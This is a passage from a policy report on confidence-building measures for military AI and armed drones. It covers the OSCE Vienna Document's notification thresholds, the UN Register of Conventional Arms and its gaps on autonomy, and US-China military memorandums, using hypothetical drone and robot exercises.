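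The objection to sharing test methods is that the rival's weapons will also work better in a war. Suppose a rival has similar recognition software, follows the navy's advice to test each kind of weather separately, and discovers the problem with haze and a low sun. Its engineers collect more images and cut the error rate in those conditions from 20% to 4%. Of every hundred trawlers that pass on such a morning, the drone now mistakes four for warships instead of twenty. But it also misses only four warships in a hundred, so the navy that gave the advice has lost its best time of day to pass undetected.

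*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023) argues that states could avoid this trade-off by cooperating on safety research and restricting access to performance research, because the two are separate. Commercial AI laboratories already publish some safety research on the same reasoning. One of the paper's examples of a safety measure is a language model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Safety and performance are fairly separate in that case, since teaching a model to refuse does not make it better at physics. They are much harder to separate in a drone, because its safety depends largely on its ability to recognise what it sees, which is also part of its performance.

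The separation works better for the functions that restrain a drone. Testers can check whether it turns back at the edge of its patrol area, whether it breaks off an attack when an operator orders it to, and what it does when it loses its radio link. A rival that tested these functions well would have fewer accidents, but its drones would not aim any better. The rival might also set its software to report a warship only at high confidence, which protects trawlers but misses more warships. If armed forces want to exchange test methods with an adversary, the tests of these restraining functions are the ones to start with.

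The Cold War offers a test of the argument. In the early 1960s, American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy decided to buy them for all American nuclear weapons held in NATO commands (The White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

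The United States then shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in the early 1960s to help it guard against the same danger, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A basic design leaves much of the work of building a lock undone, and is even less help in opening an American one. The advice to test each kind of weather separately is similar, because a rival can use it without learning anything about a particular weapon. A table of the drone's errors would be more like the code to a lock, because it would show where a particular weapon fails.

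The precedent suggests that safety devices can add to military strength. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, were so worried about security that they stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, the halt lasted until plans to fit the locks were under way. The locks made leaders more willing to deploy bombs abroad. Good testing could have the same effect on autonomous weapons, because a navy that trusts its drones will send out more of them. Americans accepted the risk of making the Soviets more willing to deploy nuclear weapons because an unauthorised launch could have killed millions of people. Few accidents with a single drone would be as bad, so the case for helping a rival is weaker, except where an accident could start a larger war.

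The locks were also relatively easy to share. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared cases of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his findings: more complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Much military AI testing is complex in this way. A government can print the rule about 3,000 trials on a single page, but its engineers probably couldn't teach another navy how to test a drone against jamming without discussing which kinds of jamming they worry about.

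Drawing on the same history, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China and instead discussing how each side manages risk or reports incidents. That would rule out some useful exchanges, such as sharing ways to test whether a drone obeys an order to break off. But RAND also found that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to keep meeting even when there is little to share.

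Such contact can outlast official relations. In 2016 China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but their rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. In July 2026 experts from the two countries met at the centre for two days of unofficial talks. The model practices for military AI also came from experts, who can keep talking and improve the text, but only their governments can release the documents needed to follow it.

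## Notifying exercises and showing new weapons: the Vienna Document

A country may want to know when and where a neighbour will fly a drone, even if it cannot see the drone's test results. European governments have given each other notice of military exercises since 1975. Their current agreement is the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include Russia, the United States and almost every European country. Their commitment to follow it is political, so no court can enforce it. The document applies in Europe as far east as the Urals and in Central Asia.

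The diplomats who designed these rules feared a surprise attack by massed tanks and infantry, so they chose to count soldiers and heavy equipment, which a foreign officer can do by eye. An army that trains with many machines and few people can stay below every limit they set.

### What the 2011 text requires

Each year in mid-December, officials gather in Vienna to exchange data on their armed forces, as the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency* describes. Each state lists its ground units down to the brigade or regiment, with their locations, manpower and major weapons. A second annual exchange, the Global Exchange of Military Information, covers a wider area. The European Leadership Network's *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox* (2025) criticises the second exchange for not keeping pace with uncrewed systems, and recommends that states report drones and AI in it. (The UN's arms register is a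 separate scheme.)

The current edition, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), requires 42 days' written notice of any land exercise under a single command that reaches one of several thresholds. If the exercise is larger still, the host must also invite observers from all the other states.

| | Give notice at | Invite observers at |
|---|---|---|
| **Troops** | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| **Battle tanks** | 250 | 300 |
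| **Armoured combat vehicles** | 500 | 500 |
| **Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm or more** | 250 | 250 |
| **Troops landing from the sea or by helicopter or parachute** | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The Vienna Document makes a large exception for snap exercises, which commanders order without telling their own troops in advance. The host can wait until the troops start moving to give notice, and it must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours.

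States can also inspect areas of each other's territory. The inspecting government names the area, and the host must reply within 24 hours. Inspectors can enter the country 36 hours after the request and have 48 hours to inspect the area, by land or from the air. The host may keep them away from "sensitive points", and no state has to accept more than three such inspections a year. Other states can use up this quota early, so a worried neighbour may find none left later in the year.

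A state worried about another state's unusual military activity can demand an explanation, and the other government has 48 hours to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first state can call a meeting with that government, and then a meeting of all the participating states. This procedure has no troop threshold, so it is the part of the document a neighbour could most easily use to question an exercise with robots.

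### An exercise with 400 soldiers and 600 machines

Suppose an army brings 400 soldiers, 250 armed ground robots and 350 armed drones to a training area near a neighbour's border. Each robot weighs two tonnes and carries a machine gun. The drones are small and built to dive into their targets, and each flies three practice runs during the exercise. The neighbour would want to know in advance.

| | Threshold for notice | This exercise | Why it escapes |
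|---|---|---|---|
| **Troops** | 9,000 | 400 | Machines do not count as troops |
| **Battle tanks** | 250 | 0 | The robots are too light and have no tank gun |
| **Armoured combat vehicles** | 500 | 0 | The class covers troop carriers, infantry fighting vehicles and vehicles with heavy guns |
| **Artillery** | 250 | 0 | A drone that explodes is not an artillery piece |
| **Landings** | 3,000 troops | 0 | Nobody lands from the sea or air |
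| **Aircraft sorties** | 200 | 1,050 | Sorties add detail to a notice but do not trigger one |

The neighbour might argue that a robot with armour plate is an armoured combat vehicle. Even if it won the argument, 250 robots would be only half the threshold.

The traditional remedy is to lower the number of troops at which an exercise must be notified. The 1975 Helsinki agreement's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* set a voluntary threshold of 25,000. Governments cut it to 13,000 in 1986 and later to 9,000. A 2012 resolution before the OSCE's parliamentary assembly called for further cuts to reflect modern warfare (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information*, 2012). This would help with small conventional exercises. But the threshold would have to fall to 400 to cover the robots,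 and armies would then have to report almost every exercise by a single battalion.

A better rule would count the machines. A first draft might read, "States will give 42 days' notice of any exercise under a single command in which 100 or more armed uncrewed vehicles or aircraft take part, whatever the number of troops." The draft says "uncrewed" rather than "autonomous" because an inspector can at least see that a vehicle has no driver.

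The draft would catch this exercise, but an army could evade it in several ways:

- **Splitting:** It could hold seven exercises with 85 or 86 machines each.
- **Disarming:** It could fly the drones with cameras and fit the warheads later. The rule could cover any machine able to carry a weapon, but a shop-bought quadcopter can carry a grenade, so ordinary infantry training would need notice too. If the rule exempted drones under 25 kilograms, manufacturers would build them at 24.
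- **Surprise:** It could call the exercise a snap drill and give notice as the first robot drove off.
- **Moving:** It could train at sea or east of the Urals. The document does not cover purely naval exercises, so the captain in the strait would get no notice from it at all.

Splitting exercises is the easiest of these to discourage. The rule could apply to the total number of machines that an army exercises within 100 kilometres and 30 days. To avoid notification, the army would then have to spread its seven exercises over about six months or move them far apart, and either way it could not practise controlling 600 machines at once, which was presumably the purpose. It might still rehearse much of that in simulation, so splitting would hamper a robot force less than a tank division, whose crews need to drive.

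No state is publicly known to have notified others of an exercise because it involved autonomous systems. Governments send their notices over a closed OSCE network and rarely publish them, so a state may have done this privately, but the 2011 text would not have required it. Armed forces that fly drones together in allied trials announce the trials in press releases, but these usually come out afterwards and serve more as publicity than as notification.

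A government could be the first to notify an exercise involving robots without waiting for new rules. Under a 2012 decision by the OSCE states, a state with no exercise above the thresholds in a given year is supposed to notify one smaller exercise. It could choose one that involves robots. This would take almost no extra effort and would give other states a precedent to cite.

### Whether new software makes a new weapon

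Paragraph 31 of the Vienna Document obliges the first state that deploys a new type of major weapon to demonstrate it to all other participating states within a year of deployment. Miotto would apply this duty to AI. In his example, an army shows foreign officers how an armoured vehicle plans its own route and adjusts it on the move, without giving them the algorithm or the training data. He expects some states would want to give such demonstrations, even to adversaries, to show off their progress.

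As written, the duty to demonstrate new types of weapons would rarely cover a software upgrade. If engineers give an existing tank software that finds and ranks targets by itself, the tank keeps the same gun, hull and name, so its owner can reasonably say it is the same type. Another paragraph supports this reading. It requires states to supply data on new "types or versions" of their major weapons, while the duty to demonstrate mentions only new types, so the drafters evidently distinguished between the two. An upgraded tank with a new designation might therefore need a new data sheet, but the sheet covers features such as guns and armament and has no entry for autonomy.

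The list of major weapons is also old. It includes tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters. A large armed drone that flies from an airfield could arguably count as a combat aircraft, and its first deployment would then call for a demonstration. The two-tonne robot with a machine gun would not be on the list.

States could fix this by agreeing that a weapon becomes a new type when its software first lets it select and engage targets without an operator. But the rule would depend on the weapon's owner to report the change, and a dishonest government could call every upgrade routine.

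A voluntary demonstration would still be worth attending if the host showed the functions that restrain a drone, for example by letting a visiting officer choose when to order it to break off an attack or when to cut its radio link. Visitors would learn little from watching it hit a target on a clear day, since the host picks the day and the target. They would still have to trust that later versions of the software behaved the same way.

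### Snap exercises and unanswered questions

Russia has often used the exception for snap exercises. In February 2014 it held a no-notice drill with about 150,000 troops while its soldiers were seizing Crimea. Inspections continued for a time. By October 2014, 27 states had carried out 19 verification actions in Ukraine and 11 states had carried out five in Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. But inspectors could not enter the areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, where inspection mattered most.

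In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their exercise Zapad, 300 below the number that would have obliged them to invite observers. Western governments believed the true total was several times larger and that Russia had divided one exercise into many. Belarus invited some observers voluntarily. A host could use the same method to hide the size of a robot exercise, and would find it easier because small machines fit in ordinary lorries.

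The procedure for demanding explanations had its hardest test in 2021 and 2022. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, Ukraine asked for an explanation, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022. Russia neither answered within 48 hours nor attended the meetings Ukraine then called. At one of them, on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

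Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia had meanwhile put similar questions to Belarus on 10 February about the Russian troops exercising there. According to the *Vienna Document* article, a Russian ambassador replied that the forces were below the limit for notification. NATO had said it expected 30,000 troops. The three countries took the matter to a meeting of all the states, recorded in the OSCE's *84th Special Joint Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*. Some of the troops they had asked about invaded Ukraine from Belarus.

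A government's refusal to answer gives its neighbours reason to worry, because an innocent explanation would be easy to give, but it does not reliably show that the government plans to attack. Russia avoided the questions in April 2021, and no invasion followed that spring. Its refusal in 2022 was informative mainly because governments could compare it with satellite pictures and intelligence. They would have had less to compare it with if the force at the border had consisted of drones stored in sheds.

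Russia had already stopped accepting inspections in January 2022, citing COVID-19, according to Graef (2025) in *From crisis to strategy*. Both Russia and Ukraine have since left the annual exchange of data, and no state had used the risk-reduction procedures during the war by the time he wrote. Western governments also pulled back, adopting a policy that excludes inspections in Russia and Belarus. The years since 2022 support the general complaint in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Strengthening the Role of the OSCE in Times of Increased Tensions* that such measures seem unable to reach their full potential when they are most needed.

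### The loss of the Open Skies flights

European states also used to photograph each other's territory from the air under the Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002. They could send unarmed aircraft at short notice, and no area could be closed to them except for safety. Representatives of the observed country were on board, and every member could obtain the pictures. The cameras could resolve objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to count vehicles in a field and sometimes identify them.

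The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Flights are now limited to Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the European Leadership Network, which also reports a shortage of certified aircraft. One expert told its researchers that nobody needs the treaty any more on technical grounds, since satellites can do much of what the flights do.

This is largely true of the photographs, which commercial firms now sell. But one government can dismiss another's satellite picture as fake or out of date, which was harder to do with an image that both sides had watched the crew take. Small states without their own satellites have lost the most. The loss matters less for military AI, since the photographs could show how many robots were on a training ground but not how their software worked.

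### Zapad 2025 and the document today

Russia and Belarus held the Zapad exercise again in September 2025. Belarus invited foreign observers, who came from 23 countries and included officers from the United States, Turkey and Hungary. Belarus said that about 7,000 troops were on its territory, which was below both troop thresholds. President Vladimir Putin said that 100,000 had taken part in the whole exercise, most of them in Russia. The observers therefore saw only a small part of it, chosen by the host. American officers had not been expected, and their attendance was probably stronger evidence of warmer relations between Washington and Minsk than of a well-functioning Vienna Document.

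A more useful exchange took place two days before the exercise began. On the night of 9 September, about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Belarus had warned Poland that drones were approaching, and Poland's chief of defence acknowledged that the warning helped. Belarus said the drones had strayed because of jamming, but the Polish government thought Russia had sent them deliberately. A quick warning of the drones' course was useful even between hostile neighbours, although it could not establish why the drones had entered Poland.

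The Vienna Document already asks states to explain hazardous military incidents through named points of contact, and Miotto suggests using them when, for example, a drone crosses a border because its navigation software fails. He also wants states to record such incidents in a shared database and to include AI in the information they exchange on budgets, research and doctrine. He is right to prefer these measures to observation and software inspection, which states would find too intrusive. But talks on doctrine need the right people to attend, and Russia's senior delegates had stayed away from the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine as early as February 2021, according to a headline in SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document*.

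States had better chances to update the Vienna Document in the past. In its news story *Vienna Document 2011*, the OSCE celebrated the current edition as the end of an 11-year deadlock. In 2016 and 2018 Western negotiators sought stronger rules, while Russia wanted states to carry out the existing ones. The GCSP's *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments* (2021) proposed that OSCE states share information on the features of partly autonomous weapons and the doctrine for using them. According to Miotto, OSCE delegates formally discussed extending the document to military AI between 2019 and 2021 but reached no agreement. He does not expect an amendment soon. The best precedent for one is the sixteen voluntary cyber security measures that the same states, including Russia, adopted between 2013 and 2016, which show that they can agree on measures concerning software.

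The 2011 text of the Vienna Document was still the current edition in early December 2026. The OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, which is responsible for it, meets most weeks. The OSCE (2026) lists eight regular meetings between 21 January and 18 March. Every agenda included the war in Ukraine twice, once as Russia's war of aggression and once under Moscow's name for it. Wounded veterans and women in the armed forces were also discussed, but no agenda summary mentioned the Vienna Document. The OSCE is in no immediate danger, since its members agreed a budget for 2027 on 27 November (OSCE, 2026). Many European states can still exchange data with each other under the document, but it has stopped working between the armies most likely to fight.

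### Missile launches in South Asia and worldwide

Two other schemes involve much smaller commitments than the Vienna Document. One is the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, whose more than 140 subscribing states promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, giving the general class of missile, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction. China has not joined, and the code does not cover cruise missiles or drones. American and Chinese forces have their own arrangement.

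Launch notifications can be checked because a launch is a single, conspicuous event. Satellites and radars detect a large rocket within minutes, so the states that own them will notice an unannounced launch. Nobody could check in this way whether a state had announced every test of a drone swarm, because a swarm may look like any other group of drones in flight.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to notify each other of large exercises near their border. On land, the agreement covers formations of a division or more, so the 400 soldiers and their robots would fall even further below its threshold than below the Vienna Document's. A second agreement, in 2005, requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests. It also requires launch sites to be at least 40 kilometres from the border and planned impact points at least 75 kilometres from it. Both agreements are easy to understand,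 which is useful between two governments that have fought several wars.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan, killing nobody. Advance notice did not help, because the 2005 agreement covers only ballistic missiles and a government cannot give three days' notice of an accident. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. For an armed drone with faulty software, a duty to call the neighbouring country within minutes would be more useful than advance notice of planned flights.

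## Reporting drones and other arms to the United Nations

Each year the United Nations asks its member states how many major weapons they sold abroad and how many they bought. It publishes the answers in the UN Register of Conventional Arms, so other states can see what a country's armed forces have been buying. The Register has listed armed drones by name since 2016, but the reporting form has no entry for how autonomous a drone is.

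### What a state reports

The General Assembly created the UN Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991, months after the Gulf War. Iraq had bought much of its arsenal abroad before it invaded Kuwait, and governments wanted earlier warning of any similar build-up.

The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. Governments report by 31 May how many items in each category they exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and which countries they traded with. They can add details, such as the model, in a remarks column. The UN also asks about small arms and invites states to report the weapons they hold and those they bought from their own factories. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, estimates that the Register captures about 90% of the global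 arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

The Register has no inspectors, but the exporting and importing states should both report a sale. If one government reports exporting six drones and the buyer reports importing four, a third government can ask both about the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, because some states report the exports they have licensed instead of the weapons they have delivered, according to the experts' report in the UN General Assembly's *Continuing operation of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (2016).

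This check works only if both the exporter and the importer report the sale. In 2024, 32 states reported importing major arms, according to UNODA, whereas SIPRI (2026) identified 162 states that received some between 2021 and 2025. Some states buy nothing in a given year, but even so, many sales are probably reported by only one side.

A single entry can still be useful. Ukraine's submission for 2007 listed tanks, artillery and small arms delivered to Kenya. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya, and investigators concluded that at least some of the arms sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Governments used Ukraine's entry in confidential talks, and its publication also made open debate possible, according to *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022).

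Some governments give more detail in their entries than others. Russia reported delivering 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the type. Belarus reported sending Serbia four MiG-29 fighters. Holtom and colleagues found that China, like Russia, gives only the number of items in each category.

### How armed drones joined the list

Every few years, a group of government experts, usually including officials from rival powers, reviews the Register. The 2006 group began discussing armed drones and considered some of them already covered by the combat aircraft category, according to the Stimson Center's *The Arms Trade Treaty*. The 2013 group told states to report drones as combat aircraft or attack helicopters but could not agree on new definitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Experts Call for Drone Reporting*.

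The 2016 group, which included American, Chinese and Russian officials, finally agreed on wording and renamed category IV "Combat aircraft and unmanned combat aerial vehicles". The new definition covers uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft "designed, equipped or modified to engage targets" with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". A drone meets this definition whether a pilot or its software picks the targets. The group also discussed "automated versions of conventional arms" but made no recommendation about them.

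The 2016 experts had seen little evidence that countries were trading armed drones with rotors, so they left the helicopter category unchanged and encouraged states to identify such drones in the comments column. The 2019 group's main change was to recommend that states report small arms in parallel with the seven categories, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work*. The 2022 group proposed adding uncrewed rotary-wing aircraft to category V, and the UN General Assembly endorsed its report that year. Governments had taken ten years to name fixed-wing armed drones in the list and another six to add those with rotors.

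A new group of 19 experts began work in December 2024 and was due to meet twice more in 2025. UNODA's list of categories still does not mention autonomy.

The definitions also leave gaps for drones with no autonomy. A reconnaissance version of a crewed fighter counts as a combat aircraft, but an unarmed reconnaissance drone does not. It is less clear how to report a drone that dives into its target, because the drone itself serves as the weapon. SIPRI observes that such drones are becoming more like short-range missiles, but the missile category has a minimum range, so the shortest-range drones could fit neither category.

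At sea, the general threshold for a warship is 500 tonnes, far above the size of most naval drones. On land, an armoured robot counts as an armoured combat vehicle if its gun is at least 12.5 mm in calibre, so an ordinary 7.62 mm machine gun does not qualify it.

### Who reports, and who stopped

Participation peaked in the early 2000s, fell by more than half and has partly recovered.

| Year | States reporting | Share declaring no transfers of major arms |
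|---|---|---|
| **2001** | 124 | 59% (average for 2000–2003) |
| **2007** | 113 | 53% |
| **2012** | 52 | 25% |
| **2015** | 54 | 26% |
| **2022** | 41 by late September | Not available; 10% in the reports for 2020 |
| **2024** | 69 | 12% |

Most of the states that stopped reporting had nothing to declare. About 60 of the 113 reports in 2007 were "nil returns", in which a state says that it neither bought nor sold major arms. By 2012 there were only 13 nil returns, and this drop accounts for about three quarters of the fall in total reports between those years. The number of states reporting exports hardly changed, averaging 31 a year in 2012–2015 and reaching 35 in 2024.

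For anyone tracking the arms trade, this makes the decline less damaging than it looks, but the decline still matters for building confidence. A country that submits a nil return tells its neighbours that it imported no armed drones that year. If it submits nothing, they cannot tell whether it imported none or failed to report its imports.

According to SIPRI (2024), the reasons for low participation are "not well understood". The 2022 experts pointed to ministries without staff to collect the figures, governments that report the same sales to several bodies, and countries that worry more about terrorism and organised crime than about tanks. Lack of staff is a plausible reason for a small state not to report, although a nil return takes little work. Political priorities probably matter more. No state has ever voted against a General Assembly resolution on the Register, yet of the 163 that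 supported one in 2011 or 2013, 69 filed no report between 2011 and 2015.

Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates arms exports, must report their trade each year. The recovery came partly because, since 2021, they have been able to let UNODA use the same report for the Register. They did so with 41 of the 70 reports counted for 2025, according to the treaty's secretariat. Its figures also suggest that total participation in the Register remains at around 70 states. But the treaty lets states keep their reports private, and 20 of the 64 that had reported for 2021 by October 2022 did so.

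Reporting is also uneven between regions. Western European and similar states sent 26 reports in 2024, while Asia and the Pacific, with more than 50 states, sent seven.

The largest drone exporters do report, though not always in useful detail. A GCSP paper describes the armed-drone market as dominated by the United States, China and Israel. All three are among the world's 20 largest arms exporters, all of which have reported at least once, according to Holtom and colleagues. But because China gives only a total for each category, readers may be unable to separate its armed drones from its crewed fighters. The gap is clearer for Iran, which did not report between 2012 and 2015, when Lebanon and Qatar were the only Middle Eastern states that did. Iran later supplied Russia with attack drones.

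### A drone that changes after delivery

Suppose a country on the disputed strait buys six armed drones from abroad. A pilot ashore flies each one and approves every shot. Later the manufacturer sends an update that lets the drones find, select and attack ships by themselves.

| | What happens | What the Register shows |
|---|---|---|
| **2024** | The buyer receives six piloted drones | Six uncrewed combat aircraft, in both countries' reports |
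| **2025** | The manufacturer sends the update | Nothing |
| **2026** | The buyer receives two more drones with the new software installed | Two more uncrewed combat aircraft |

The captain of the foreign frigate can learn from the Register that the buyer has imported eight armed drones. The Register does not record the update, because software is not in any of its seven categories. Even if both governments fill in every column honestly, the two drones delivered in 2026 look the same in the Register as the first six did. If the buyer also volunteers a list of the weapons it holds, that list will show six drones both before and after the update.

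The Register can also miss a change in hardware. If a state imports an unarmed drone and fits missiles to it at home, it has no second import to report. Neighbouring states might still detect the change by photographing the missiles.

If the buyer had assembled the drones at home under licence, even the original six might not have been reported. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) warns that such deals are becoming more common, and that states do not report them as transfers because no complete weapon crosses a border.

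### What a question about autonomy would have to ask

A yes-or-no column for autonomy would produce answers that nobody could compare, because a buyer that installs an autonomy update but still has a pilot approve each shot could answer either way.

| Question on the form | Answer for the updated drone |
|---|---|
| Is it autonomous? | No by China's definition, because a pilot has control; arguably yes by the American one, because the software can attack without the pilot |
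| Does an operator select every target? | Yes, until the crew changes mode |
| Can its installed software select and attack a target that no operator has selected? | Yes |

The last question is the best of these because the answer does not depend on the owner's current procedures or choice of definition. It still needs a rule for homing missiles. Many anti-ship missiles search an area and choose a ship after launch, and if they all counted, a "yes" would do little to identify new kinds of weapon. The form could exclude weapons that attack only within a specific group of targets chosen by an operator, as the American directive does, but then governments would have to agree on how large a group can be. They could draw on UNIDIR's guides to uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels, which it published partly for the Register's expert groups and which include the *Uncrewed Aerial Systems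 Primer* (2023).

Annual reporting would also be slow. If states reported by 31 May each year on their position at the previous 31 December, they would not have to report software installed on 1 January 2026 until 31 May 2027, 17 months later. A duty to report major updates within 30 days would be more useful, but governments that fail to submit an annual form are unlikely to report more often.

Also, the question belongs in the yearly list of holdings rather than the import report. An import report describes a drone as it was on arrival, so it could not record the 2025 update. A list of holdings could record it, but only 15 states supplied one in 2024.

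Comparing the buyer's and seller's reports would also become a weaker check. A manufacturer's government could confirm an update it had licensed for export, but if the buyer's own engineers wrote the software, nobody abroad could confirm what it did.

### Whether the Register is a good model for autonomous weapons

Governments could extend the Register to autonomous weapons or build a similar one for them. Either would take little extra work, because the UN already has the forms and an annual deadline, officials in many capitals know how to report, and 175 states have reported at least once. The Register has also been a model for other agreements. OSCE states adopted its categories for their own exchange of information on arms transfers, and an inter-American convention and the Arms Trade Treaty later drew on it too.

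The Register's main weakness for this purpose is that it concentrates on trade, while the countries most likely to field autonomous weapons can build them at home. SIPRI reports that China's arms imports fell by 72% between 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 as it made more of its own weapons. An American or Chinese navy drone over the strait would normally not have been imported. States may report purchases from their own factories, but only five did so in 2024. Every expert group has discussed treating such purchases the same way as imports, but the 2022 group's only change was to offer an optional form.

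Expanding the Register would also be politically difficult. At a UN meeting in October 2025, Russia called the Register a key transparency mechanism but was sceptical of attempts to widen its scope, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia objected that others had used the Register for unrelated purposes, such as deciding what an arms embargo covers. The 2016 report counted only two cases in which the Security Council had used the Register's definitions for embargoes, so the worry looks exaggerated. But a formal category for autonomous weapons would give the Council a ready-made definition if it wanted to ban their sale to a particular country.

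Even a well-worded question would be easy to evade. A navy could keep the targeting software on a server, truthfully answer that its drones did not have it, and install it when a crisis began. A "yes" would be more believable than a "no", because few governments would want to alarm their neighbours by falsely claiming to have autonomous weapons, except perhaps to deter an attack.

The count of drones would still give rivals an upper limit on how many can choose their own targets. If a navy accurately declares eight armed drones of a certain type, at most eight of that type can do so, whatever software it installs. This is useful for planning, but a cautious captain would have to treat all eight as autonomous.

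A government could report more without waiting for a new category. In 2016 the experts told states to use the comments column for armed drones with rotors until the definitions covered them. An exporter could now use the same column to give a drone's model, its software version at delivery and whether that version can select and attack targets without an operator.

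## Official talks between the US and Chinese militaries

Without direct talks, a government can only guess what a puzzling entry in the UN Register means. The US and Chinese armed forces have set up several channels for asking each other questions since 1998, and their governments have talked about AI since 2024. The military channels and the AI talks have mostly been separate. Military officers discuss ships, aircraft and hotlines, while diplomats and, since 2026, treasury and trade officials discuss AI.

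### The 2014 memorandum

On 19 August 2014 a Chinese fighter intercepted an American patrol aircraft east of Hainan Island. The fighter flew with its wingtip within 20 feet of the American plane's, then rolled over the larger aircraft. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, the incident spurred Washington to seek an agreement before the two presidents met that November. The defence ministries signed two memorandums of understanding. One sets out rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and a later annex extended it to aircraft. The other, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities*, covers advance notice between the two sides.

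The notification memorandum is voluntary and has no end date, and either side can withdraw by writing to the other. Officers at about colonel level are supposed to meet once a year to review the notices each side has given. They meet just before the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the regular policy meeting between the two ministries. The memorandum's text is public, but neither side may show a notice to a third party without the other's written approval.

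Annex I covers policy and strategy. The two sides intend to brief each other on white papers, strategies, major speeches, legal information and changes in defence policy. Briefings can take place before a document is published or at the same time. Either side can also ask to meet the people who wrote it.

Under Annex II, which covers exercises, the host invites the other side to observe at least eight weeks ahead, and the other side accepts or declines, both in writing. The host decides what the observers will see and must ask for the consent of any third country that is co-hosting. Unlike the Vienna Document, the annex has no thresholds above which a host must invite observers, even for an exercise with 100,000 soldiers, though a host could choose to invite them to one with 400 soldiers and 600 machines.

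Outsiders cannot tell how much either annex has been used, because neither government has published the yearly lists of notices. Before 2014, the United States gave far more notices and invitations than it received, according to The National Interest, and the memorandum was meant to correct this. No public figures show whether it did. In an early assessment for AMTI, a maritime project at CSIS, Mira Rapp-Hooper and Bonnie Glaser suspected that the two sides had made the memorandums voluntary and confidential because they could not have agreed otherwise.

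The two sides can add annexes by mutual consent, but each wanted one that the other would not accept. AMTI reported that the United States pressed for notice of missile launches, while some Chinese officers said privately that they wanted notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. China has since given notice of at least one missile launch without an annex. In September 2024, the Pentagon said that Beijing had told it in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific.

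Rapp-Hooper and Glaser proposed that if either government publicised a dangerous encounter, the two memorandums were not working. By that test they failed for a time. In October 2023 the Pentagon published pictures and videos of risky Chinese intercepts and counted more than 180 in two years, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported fewer after the two presidents met that November. The texts had not changed, so the improvement probably owed more to orders from Beijing than to the memorandums.

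The two governments also described the 2014 agreements differently. American officials talked about preventing accidents. Ben Rhodes, then a deputy national security adviser, said it was "incredibly important that we avoid inadvertent escalation", according to a report republished by U.S. Pacific Command. Chinese writers put more weight on the relationship between the two militaries. *Breakthroughs in the US and China's New Military Relations* (Zhang, 2014) presented the memorandums as a foundation for a new form of military relations, and China Daily's *Ten breakthroughs of China's military diplomacy in 2014* (2014) called them the first mechanisms of their kind between the two forces. These views are compatible while relations are good, but when relations worsen, officials who see contact mainly as a way to prevent accidents will want more of it, and officials who see it as a sign of good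 relations will want less.

### Notifying a policy on autonomous weapons

Annex I is broad enough to cover a policy on autonomous weapons. It describes adjustments to defence policy made through official publications, and the Pentagon made one when it reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023. American officials could have briefed the Chinese defence ministry on the day of release. Chinese officers could then have asked to meet the drafters to find out what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means for a drone that has lost its radio link. Neither side is publicly known to have used the annex this way, and in January 2023 China was refusing most military contacts.

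The annex would be just as useful to American officials, who could use it to ask whether the Chinese armed forces have adopted the two categories in China's 2022 UN paper, and how they handle a jammed drone that fits neither.

The annex covers policies and announcements, so neither side would have to disclose in such a briefing that a particular drone had received new targeting software. The briefing also depends on a document being published, and the Pentagon may not publish its revised directive. Because notices are confidential, Japan and the Philippines, whose ships also sail near Chinese drones, would learn nothing from a briefing in Beijing.

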